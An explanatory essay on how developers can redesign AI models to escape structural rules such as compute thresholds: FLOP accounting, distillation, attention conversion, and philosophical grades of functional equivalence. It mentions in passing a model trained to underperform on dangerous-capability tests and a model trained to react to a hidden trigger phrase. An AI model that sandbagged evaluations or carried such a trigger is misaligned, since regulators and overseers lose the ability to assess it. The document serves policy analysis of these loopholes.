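# Engineering around structural criteria: rules about how a system is built, and redesigns that keep what it does

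## Rules that look at how a thing is built

Many rules define what they cover by how it is built. A law on artificial intelligence may apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and an export rule may apply to chips that transfer data above a certain rate. Engineers can often change such a feature and keep the system's performance. The rule then no longer covers the system, even though it does much the same work as systems that are covered.

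California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, places duties on the developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Suppose that one developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a second, with cleaner data and a better training method, trains an equally able model with 9.6 × 10^25. Only the first is a frontier model under the Act, although both write code equally well and would be equally useful to someone attacking a computer network.

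### Counting the arithmetic

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe a model as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters step by step. For a language model, the data are text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inference is the use of the finished model, which computes a reply to a user's prompt with its parameters fixed. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition, and training compute is the total number of these steps in training. Training compute is a quantity, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled.

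Nobody has to count the steps one by one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived an estimate from the way a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, processes a token. On the forward pass through the network each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs 2 operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much, another 4. Hence

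C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. If the second developer's model has 400 billion parameters and trained on 40 trillion tokens, then

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

which is 4 percent under the Californian line. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would carry it over. So would enough fine-tuning (further training on specialised data), because the Act adds that to the total. The first developer's 1.2 × 10^26 corresponds to a model of 500 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text.

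The estimate can also start from the hardware. By Heim and Koessler's figures, an Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak rate performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Fifty thousand of them running at half that rate would need about twenty weeks to reach 9.6 × 10^25. The Commission accepts either method, and any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. For an estimate of 9.6 × 10^25, that margin is 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, so under a tolerance like the Commission's, nobody could be certain whether the model is above or below California's threshold.

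The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, but many models are not dense. The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes one in *Kimi K2* (2025). It has 1 trillion parameters, uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the training run, while counting all of them, as for a dense model, would give 9.3 × 10^25. The European threshold of 10^25 lies between the two. A dense model of that size would probably be somewhat more capable, so the comparison is not between equally capable models, but it does show how much one design decision can change the count.

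Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 8 × 10^11 operations per token for the 400-billion-parameter model. The model would have to process 120 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training. Widely used models can pass that point. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the existing compute-threshold regimes, found none that attaches an obligation to inference.

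### Structure, function and proxy

A structural criterion classifies a thing by how it is built or made, using features such as a model's training compute or parameter count, a chip's data rate, or the presence of feedback loops in a network. A functional criterion classifies a thing by what it does or can do. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) points out that "frontier" has definitions of both kinds. California's definition is structural, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a functional one. Under the Forum's definition, a general-purpose model counts as frontier if it outperforms, on common benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Applying California's definition requires the training records, whereas applying the Forum's requires running the model. The research group Epoch AI, writing with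 staff of Google DeepMind, draws the same contrast and objects that compute thresholds are based on a model's structure and don't account for what it can do once it has tools.

Legislators use training compute as a proxy, a feature they measure because it tends to go with what they want to regulate. The evidence for the link is good. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, when developers divide that compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and lower loss tends to bring greater capability. The two models in the example are far beyond the range of the runs that produced this relation, but if it still holds and both developers used the same methods, the larger run's loss would be about 1 percent lower. The methods may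 differ, however. Heim and Koessler state the link "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and an engineer can change both.

Let T be the property that lawmakers want to govern and S the feature that their rule measures. In the Californian case, T is the ability to contribute to a catastrophe and S is a training run above 10^26 FLOP. The rule works as long as things with T also have S. Engineering around a structural criterion means changing a design to remove S while keeping T, so that the rule no longer applies, whether or not avoidance was the motive. This is possible only if something can have T without S. A claim that a redesign keeps T is always about particular tasks and a particular tolerance, since two models may match on every benchmark anyone has run and differ on the next one.

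Rules of this kind also wrongly cover some things that have S but lack T. For example, an enormous training run may produce a harmless model. The developer then has to do some needless paperwork, whereas the mistake at issue here leaves a dangerous system unexamined.

### Evasion, avoidance and efficiency

A capable model can escape scrutiny under a compute threshold because its developer broke the law, because its developer legally kept training below the threshold, or because training came to require less compute. Outside observers may not be able to tell which of these happened.

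Evasion means breaking the rule and concealing it. For example, a developer might train with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and report 9.6 × 10^25. The false report involves no engineering, so S is still present and the law still applies, but the regulator does not know it. Such a lie would be hard to catch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the European, American and British regimes all rely on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also warns of "creative ways" of accounting for compute, and of structuring, or splitting one large job into parts that each fall below a reporting line.

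A developer who practises avoidance stays within the law and chooses a design because it falls under the threshold. It might stop training at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and spend the rest of its budget on something that doesn't count toward the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several techniques that reduce training compute while preserving capability, such as reusing an existing model or using more computation at inference, and treats them as potential legal loopholes. It also cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a compute threshold gives providers a reason to tune their models to fit beneath it without making them any less dangerous. This argument about incentives establishes that developers could profit from avoidance, which is weaker evidence than a documented case.

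Efficiency gains are much better documented. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. According to Epoch AI, new methods of training models to reason after the main training run let developers cut that run's compute roughly tenfold at equal performance, and competition pushed OpenAI to release quickly. Epoch AI's explanation does not involve any statute. Moonshot AI's president, Yutong Zhang, said that a shortage of compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", as Fortune (2026) reported.

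Gains like these add up quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that requires 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP today would require 9.6 × 10^25 in about three months, so the developer in the opening example could fall below SB 53's threshold without knowing the law exists. Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual technical progress rather than circumvention, and they expect it to weaken a threshold slowly.

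In practice, a developer may want both a cheaper model and less paperwork, and only its internal memos would show which consideration came first. Whether a redesign is a false report, lawful avoidance or a real improvement affects both blame and remedy. A regulator can fairly punish a false report but has no ground to punish a better algorithm, and lawful avoidance is harder to judge. Penalties deter false reports, but only a change in the rule can address lawful avoidance and better algorithms.

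The developer's motive doesn't affect whether the rule still works. California wanted public information about the models most able to do serious harm. If an equally capable model falls below the threshold, its developer does not have to report on it to the state. The legislature partly acknowledged this problem when it found, in the Act, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may in future pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

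### Why lawmakers choose structure anyway

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations used to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which sets a threshold at the same 10^26 operations.

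The reasons for coming back to compute are practical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges that regulating by capability would be more direct, but argues that governments often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release. Compute is known sooner, because a developer has to book the chips and so can work out P and D before the run begins. Two people with the same records will arrive at roughly the same number. Outsiders can check it, at least in principle, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, which must review the definitions every year from 2027, to aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that other parties can verify. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

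Capability tests do poorly on most of these points. Small changes in a prompt's wording shift the scores, test questions leak into training data, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the questions that test for dangerous abilities. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also far harder than showing that it has one.

Still, there is little outside verification of compute so far. Epoch AI keeps a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, and for some of them, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, it had to infer the compute from benchmark scores. This means inferring structure from function, the reverse of what a compute threshold assumes.

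Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter to select models for closer study. That study should then determine which safeguards a model needs. This division of labour is sensible, and it answers the complaint that compute measures risk crudely. It does less to solve the problem of redesign, since a model that falls below the threshold never gets the closer study.

The same pattern of T and S appears in four fields. AI laws in Europe and in American states use training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability. Some proposed criteria for consciousness and welfare in AI systems are based on feedback loops or a certain physical organisation, and on some theories that structure is the thing in question rather than a proxy for it. American export controls on AI chips set limits on processing speed and data rates, and chipmakers designed products to stay under them.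 Vehicle emission rules relied on a laboratory test, and some carmakers installed software that detected the test and reduced emission controls on the road.

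## What it means for two systems to do the same thing

A developer has engineered around a structural criterion only if the redesigned system still does what the original did. Engineers call two such systems functionally equivalent. The term covers several relations of different strength, so two systems can be equivalent in one sense but not in another.

### Grades of equivalence

A program can compute the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them one at a time. For n = 100, it returns 5,050. Another program can match it in at least five ways.

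In the weakest sense, two systems do the same thing if they give the same outputs on a test set. If an examiner tests every whole number from 1 to 100, a program that stores those hundred answers will pass, but it has no answer for 101.

A program can also give the same outputs within a tolerance. One that returns n²/2 is never exactly right, but its error stays below 1 percent whenever n is 100 or more. At n = 10 it returns 50 instead of 55, which is 9 percent too low, so a tolerance means little without a stated range of inputs. With AI models, the tester must also choose what to compare. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) distinguishes ε-equivalence, in which the outputs of two networks never differ by more than a set amount ε, from top-1 equivalence, in which both networks always rank the same answer first. Neither guarantees the other. If one network gives a picture a 51 percent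 chance of showing a cat and a 49 percent chance of showing a dog, and another gives the reverse, their outputs differ by only two percentage points but they rank different animals first. A third network that gives the cat 99 percent ranks the same animal first as the first network does, but their outputs differ by 48 points.

Giving the same outputs on all inputs is more demanding. A program that computes n(n+1)/2 meets this standard because it agrees with the original for every n. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, treats agreement on all possible data as stricter than agreement on a subset of the data or on a particular distribution.

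Two systems share an algorithm if they also reach their outputs by the same steps. The formula uses one addition, one multiplication and one division, while the original program uses 99 additions to reach 5,050. They are different algorithms for the same function. A clerk who adds the numbers one at a time with a pencil follows the same algorithm as the original program.

The clerk and the computer still differ in their fine-grained causal organisation. Two systems share this organisation only if their parts correspond one to one and depend on each other in the same way. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2021) discusses two circuits for a tollbooth that counts in cycles of eight. Both go through the same eight abstract states in the same order, so they are the same machine when described as a sequence of states. They differ when described component by component, because one has feedback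 between its components and the other has none, and a state that the first stores as 100 is stored by the second as 111.

Speed, cost and reliability may or may not count as part of what a system does. For n = 1 trillion, a computer that performs a billion additions per second would take about 17 minutes to add the numbers one at a time, while the formula would give the answer at once. Someone with a deadline of one second would not consider the two programs equivalent. More attempts can sometimes make up for low reliability. A system that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has about a 90 percent chance of solving it at least once in 22 independent attempts. It can therefore replace a system that succeeds nine times out of ten if the user can recognise a correct answer and failures do no harm. It could not do so in a car, where the first failure may be fatal.

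### Different numbers, same function

Neural networks offer a case in which equivalence on all inputs is exact and easy to prove. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network with a single such neuron computes

f(x) = v · max(0, wx)

where w is the weight on the way into the neuron and v the weight on the way out. With w = 2 and v = 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 6. With w = 20 and v = 0.3, it also gives 6. The two versions agree on every other input too, because multiplying w by a positive number multiplies the neuron's activity by that number, and dividing v by the same number cancels the change. Rewriting a network's internal numbers in this way, so that they differ and the outputs don't, is called reparameterisation.

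The weight w has risen tenfold, and the largest weight in the network has gone from 3 to 20. A hypothetical rule for networks with any weight above 10 would cover the second version but not the first. The second version's owner could avoid the rule with one multiplication and one division.

Subtler measurements, such as the curvature of the loss, also change. Suppose that the correct output y for x = 1 is 6, and that the training loss is ½(f − y)². Both versions have a loss of zero. The curvature of the loss in v, which measures how steeply the loss climbs as v moves away from its best value, is (wx)². This is 4 in the first version and 400 in the second. If v increases by 0.1, the first version's output rises from 6 to 6.2 and its loss to 0.02, while the second version's output rises to 8 and its loss to 2.

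This kind of curvature was central to a debate about why trained networks generalise, meaning that they do well on data they have not seen. One hypothesis was that training tends to find flat minima, settings of the weights around which the loss rises slowly, and that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used rescaling to show that this hypothesis could not be right as it stood. They proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with some curvature has an exact equivalent with arbitrarily large curvature. The two versions give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well.

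Among the networks that ordinary training produces, those that generalise well do tend to sit in flatter minima, and Dinh and colleagues did not dispute this. But the correlation fails when someone deliberately rewrites the weights. This is a concern for anyone choosing a proxy for a rule, because a feature can track the regulated property well across every existing system and stop doing so once developers have a reason to change it. Some measures are harder to manipulate. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem, using rescaling alone, with a measure that checks sharpness only in randomly chosen directions.

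Later work extended the point from weights to internal activity. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied small ReLU networks that output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They compared the networks by which inputs produced similar activity in the hidden neurons. After neurons were added, duplicated and rescaled, networks that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity. Duplication also shows that networks with different numbers of parameters can compute the same function, since an engineer can replace one neuron with two copies, each with half the original output weight, without changing any output.

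Requiring a standard form could partly protect a rule against rescaling. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which choosing the equivalent version with the smallest overall weights makes the internal geometry unique. In the one-neuron example, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when w and v are both about 2.45. An inspector who converted each network to this form before measuring it would get the same result for both versions. A rule about training compute doesn't need this protection, because rewriting a finished model doesn't change how much computation was used to train it. Redesigns that do lower training compute usually preserve behaviour only approximately, which makes equivalence much harder to prove.

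### Why equivalence is hard to establish

Testing two language models on the same prompts can show that they usually agree, but not that they always do. If they agree on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use, we can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts. That could still mean almost 300,000 disagreements over a billion prompts. The test also gives no assurance about unusual prompts, such as one containing a rare phrase that a developer has trained one of the models to react to. Testing every prompt is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens.

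A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) describes a method that translates two networks, and the claim that they disagree on some input, into one logical formula. A program called a solver searches for an input that makes the formula true. If none exists, the networks are equivalent in the chosen sense; otherwise, the solver typically supplies one as a counterexample.

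Searching for an input on which two systems differ can be very hard. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks ever differ by ε or more is NP-complete. For problems of this kind, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Finding a violation of top-1 equivalence is also NP-complete, according to *Revisiting Differential Verification*.

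No procedure can decide, for every pair of computer programs, whether they compute the same function. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, as opposed to properties of its text. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its function has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. One such property is equivalence to a reference program, such as one that adds the numbers from 1 to n. A checker that always decided this correctly could also decide whether any program M stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. It would check a new program that runs M, ignores the result, and then adds the numbers from 1 to n. If M stops, the new program is equivalent to the reference. If M runs forever, the new program never answers,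 so it is not equivalent.

The theorem assumes programs with no limit on memory or running time. A network that processes a prompt of limited length once, on a real chip, has finitely many possible inputs, so someone could in principle compare two such networks on every input. Systems that run repeatedly on their own output are closer to what the theorem assumes. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies ReLU networks only four neurons wide that feed their output back in as input. It examines whether any starting point in one region ever leads to a second region, as an engineer might check whether a controller can reach an unsafe state. This problem is NP-complete when the limit on the number of steps is small relative to the size of the problem, provably harder when the limit can be exponentially large, and undecidable when there is no limit. The undecidability result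 relies on exact arithmetic, which real chips only approximate, and it concerns what one network can reach, not whether two are equivalent. However, many functional rules would require checking what a system can reach.

Despite these results, it can still be possible to prove that two particular systems do the same thing. The proof for the rescaled neuron took one sentence because we knew how one version was made from the other. A developer who has rewritten a model step by step may be able to document that its behavior stayed the same, while a regulator who receives only the two finished networks may be unable to tell whether it did.

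### A machine that looks up its answers

Two systems may behave identically and still differ in a way that matters. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, contains the best-known example. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. A machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine can hold a sensible conversation for an hour on any subject, but Block said it "has the intelligence of a toaster".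 The programmers did all the thinking in advance. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block considered an estimate that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 meaningful possibilities. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and that a counterexample to such a claim only has to be possible. This reply works against a definition of intelligence, but the number of conversations still rules out replacing AI models with lookup tables in practice.

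Defenders of the behavioural view could amend it to require sensible replies without an explosive amount of searching. Block answered that this gives up the original position, because the amendment is a condition on internal processing. The point applies to functional rules in general. A limit on response time or price can still describe what the system delivers, but a limit on how much computation it performs inside is a structural condition.

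Philosophers still disagree about what the example proves. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of how it processes information. The dispute hardly matters for a rule about misuse. If the stored conversations included competent advice on making a weapon, the machine would be as dangerous during that hour as an expert with the same answers, even though its training compute would be zero.

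### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers defends a much stricter kind of equivalence as sufficient for conscious experience. He specifies a system's functional organisation by its components, the states each can take, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs, regardless of what the components are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation at a grain fine enough to determine their behaviour and are in corresponding states. Chalmers expects the level of individual neurons to be fine enough for the brain. His principle of organisational invariance holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind.

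His argument starts by supposing the opposite, that a silicon isomorph of a person has no experience. Imagine that surgeons turn the person into the isomorph by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to signals in the same way. The person is watching a basketball game and sees bright red and yellow uniforms. The organisation never changes, so the person's behaviour doesn't either. If experience vanished abruptly at some neuron, the laws of nature would contain a sudden break unlike any other we know. If it faded gradually, someone halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see only a tepid pink but sincerely report bright red, even though nothing was wrong with his reasoning. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes, without claiming a proof, that the silicon system would have the full experience.

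Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, objects that there is another possibility. Suppose consciousness is a pattern of activity that involves the brain as a whole. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less clear that the pattern counts as brain activity, but there is no definite point at which it stops counting. It would then be indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but definite that he has no other, such as seeing pink, so he would not be a conscious person who is badly wrong about his own mind. Chalmers could reply with his view that consciousness has no borderline cases. Mogensen answers that few explicit arguments support that view, and that the gradual evolution of humans from single cells makes a sharp boundary hard to believe. Chalmers has shown that denying his principle has unwelcome consequences, but someone who accepts borderline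 consciousness can avoid many of them.

Even if the principle is true, it covers few of the redesigns discussed here. A functional isomorph keeps every dependency between components, including every feedback loop. An engineer who removes the loops but preserves the outputs has built a system with a different organisation, so the principle does not imply that its experiences, if any, are the same. The principle may also not cover changes in speed. Chalmers admits that one of his thought experiments, in which a switch alternates between a neural circuit and its silicon copy, does not work directly if the copy runs much faster or slower, though he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone altered experience.

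### Choosing a grade for a rule

A law that covered "any model functionally equivalent to a frontier model" would not tell a developer much. Anyone could escape it by altering a single reply if equivalence meant the same outputs on all inputs, and a developer could prepare a model for one published test if it meant the same scores on that test. To cover the second developer in the opening example, whose model fell 4 percent short of California's threshold, lawmakers would have to name the tasks, such as finding flaws in software. They would also have to say how close the success rates must be and how much time, how much money and how many attempts each model gets.

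The right grade depends on the purpose of the rule. The two circuits that Ganesh discusses are interchangeable for someone collecting tolls, but they might not be if the question were whether a system has experiences, and so whether its welfare matters. Integrated information theory identifies experience with a system's cause-effect structure, meaning how its parts affect one another. Albantakis (2025) explains in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that the theory implies the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience, despite having more neurons than the cortex, because its wiring is modular and runs mostly in one direction. On such a theory, two networks with identical outputs can differ in whether they are conscious, which critics use as an objection in the unfolding argument. Ganesh defends a kind of functionalism based only on abstract states, which implies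 that either both circuits are conscious or neither is. A regulator concerned with the welfare of two such systems would have to settle this disagreement before treating them alike, while one concerned with misuse would not.

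## Three ways to change a model's structure and keep what it does

Developers who want a cheaper model, or one that a rule doesn't cover, can train a small model to imitate a large one, replace part of a trained model's architecture, or keep the model as it is and give it more time, more attempts or better tools. Unlike rescaling a neuron, these methods preserve what a model does only approximately, and each preserves some abilities better than others.

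### Training one model to imitate another

Distillation uses a trained model, the teacher, to train another, the student, which is usually smaller. Ordinary training raises the probability that a language model gives to the token that actually comes next in a text. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's prediction, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose a text begins "The cat slept on the" and the teacher has only three candidates for the next word. It gives each one a score, called a logit: 4 for "sofa", 2 for "rug" and 0 for "moon". The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. If the text continues with "sofa", ordinary training treats "rug" and "moon" as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities also show that "rug" is far more likely than "moon",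 so each sentence provides more to learn from.

Developers can bring out more of this information by dividing all the logits by a number τ, the temperature, before they apply softmax. At τ = 2, the three probabilities become 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the loss for one token as

L = −τ² × Σ p(a) × log q(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(a) is the student's, both at temperature τ. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The factor τ² keeps the training updates at roughly the same size when the temperature changes. During training both models process the same text, and the loss determines how the student's parameters change while the teacher's stay fixed. Many developers add the ordinary loss on the real next token.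 In the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, a temperature of 1 produced the best students.

This version requires the teacher's logits, which companies don't usually give outsiders in full. A developer can instead collect the teacher's written answers to many prompts and train the student on them as ordinary text. These answers carry less information than the logits because they show which tokens the teacher chose but not the probabilities behind the choice. Generating the text also takes computation. Epoch AI estimates this computation at about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, a Microsoft model that learned partly from text by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considers that share unusually high.

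### How much distillation saves

The most quoted savings come from older models. DistilBERT, distilled from Google's BERT in 2019, had 40 percent fewer parameters and kept 97 percent of BERT's performance on language-understanding tests. Training it took about 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT, according to Epoch AI. BERT classified short texts and could not hold a conversation, so this result is a poor guide to current systems. The MiniLLM experiments of 2023 used models that write text. In the MiniLLM data plotted by Pistillo and Villalobos, the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60 percent less training compute.

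Pistillo and Villalobos nevertheless advise regulators to allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold. They infer this mainly from the size of student models. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than BERT, and Orca, a 2023 model with 13 billion parameters, learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 with about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. But size is an unreliable guide to compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. DistilBERT had only 40 percent fewer parameters than BERT but used 97 percent less compute. A student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters also may not perform as well. Tenfold may be a sensible upper bound for a cautious regulator, but the MiniLLM figure is better evidence of what developers save at equal performance.

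Busbridge and colleagues studied the question more systematically. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1 percent. If the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of student compute, which is higher for larger students. They also found a capacity gap, in which the student improves with the teacher at first but eventually gets worse as the teacher keeps improving, because a small model cannot imitate a much more capable one closely enough to benefit. Some students outperformed their teachers, but a developer can't expect to distill a frontier model's abilities into an arbitrarily small student.

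### Someone has to train the teacher

Policies on training compute typically count only the student's own run, as Epoch AI points out. The full cost has three parts. With the usual approximation of 2 operations per parameter for a forward pass, the formula in Busbridge and colleagues becomes

C ≈ 6 × P_S × D_S + 2 × P_T × D_S + 6 × P_T × D_T

where P_S and P_T are the student's and the teacher's parameter counts, D_S is the number of tokens used for distillation, and D_T is the number used to train the teacher. The middle term is the cost of running the teacher to get its predictions.

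The first developer in the opening example has a model of 500 billion parameters that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Suppose it distils this model into a student of 100 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and running the teacher takes another 10^25. Including the teacher's training, the total is 1.36 × 10^26 FLOP. The student's own run is about 4 percent of that and falls below both the European and Californian thresholds. Testing would be needed to find out whether the student could do the same damage as its teacher, but its training compute no longer indicates how much computation went into its abilities.

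Distillation has increased the total here. Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer trains a teacher for the sake of a single student, the student always ends up worse than a model of the same size trained directly with the whole budget. So distillation is worthwhile only if the teacher has other uses or somebody else has paid for it. Developers use it for ordinary commercial reasons, since small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

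A compute threshold could give developers another reason to distill a model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who trains a teacher above the threshold, keeps it off the market, and sells only a student that falls below the threshold. They note that this plan would depend on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether regulators look for models used only internally. They give no example of a company that has done this.

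### Distilling a rival's model

The teacher may also belong to a competitor, in which case the student's developer avoids the cost of training it. In 2026 this became a dispute between governments. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of violating its terms of service by generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic also called distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" that leading labs apply to their own models. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models.

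On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory. The agencies described distillation campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times).

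Neither side disputes that developers train models on other models' outputs, but they disagree about whether it was legitimate here. The published numbers don't show how much the Chinese models gained. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. But developers tend to use such text late in training, when a little data can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

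Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as methods of detecting distillation improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is plausible for future versions, which would need a newer teacher, but a finished student keeps its abilities after its developer loses access to the teacher. Unless a law takes a model's origin into account, a compute threshold would also miss the teacher's contribution, because the computation for training the teacher took place in another company's data centres before the student's training began.

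### Replacing the attention layers

Distillation can also transfer a model's abilities to a different architecture of the same size. Engineers most often replace attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier text. For each new token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages those tokens' values, giving more weight to the ones whose keys match best. The layer therefore has to store every key and value, and after 100,000 tokens it makes 100,000 comparisons to process the next one.

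Linear attention replaces this growing store with a table of fixed size, called the state. In its simplest form,

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

output_t = S_t q_t

where q_t, k_t and v_t are the query, key and value for token t, and v_t k_tᵀ is the table obtained by multiplying each number in the value by each number in the key. The layer adds each token's table to the state and then looks up the answer to the current query. State-space models work in a similar way but have more elaborate rules for what to keep and what to let fade. Memory and work per token no longer grow with the length of the text, but the layer has only a compressed summary of what came before.

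In the converted layer, the state at each step depends on the state at the previous step, which creates a loop that the attention layer did not have. A structural criterion based on such loops might classify the original and converted models differently, even if they gave similar answers.

In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) describe how to make the change without training a new model. They copy the transformer and substitute a new layer for each attention layer, carrying over the old weights wherever the two designs have a matching part. They then give each new layer the same input as the layer it will replace and train it on 100 million tokens to reduce the squared difference between their outputs. Next they discard the old layers and distil, training the whole converted model to match the original's next-token probabilities on another 250 to 700 million tokens. Finally,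 they train the converted model on longer texts.

They converted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The largest conversion cost less than $2,000. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 83.4 to 77.5 percent, but it matched or slightly beat the original on several tests of everyday reasoning. Training the converted model on 700 million tokens takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, around one part in 33,000 of the European threshold. Nobody could train a comparable model from scratch with that little compute. The converted model's ability came from Alibaba's original training run.

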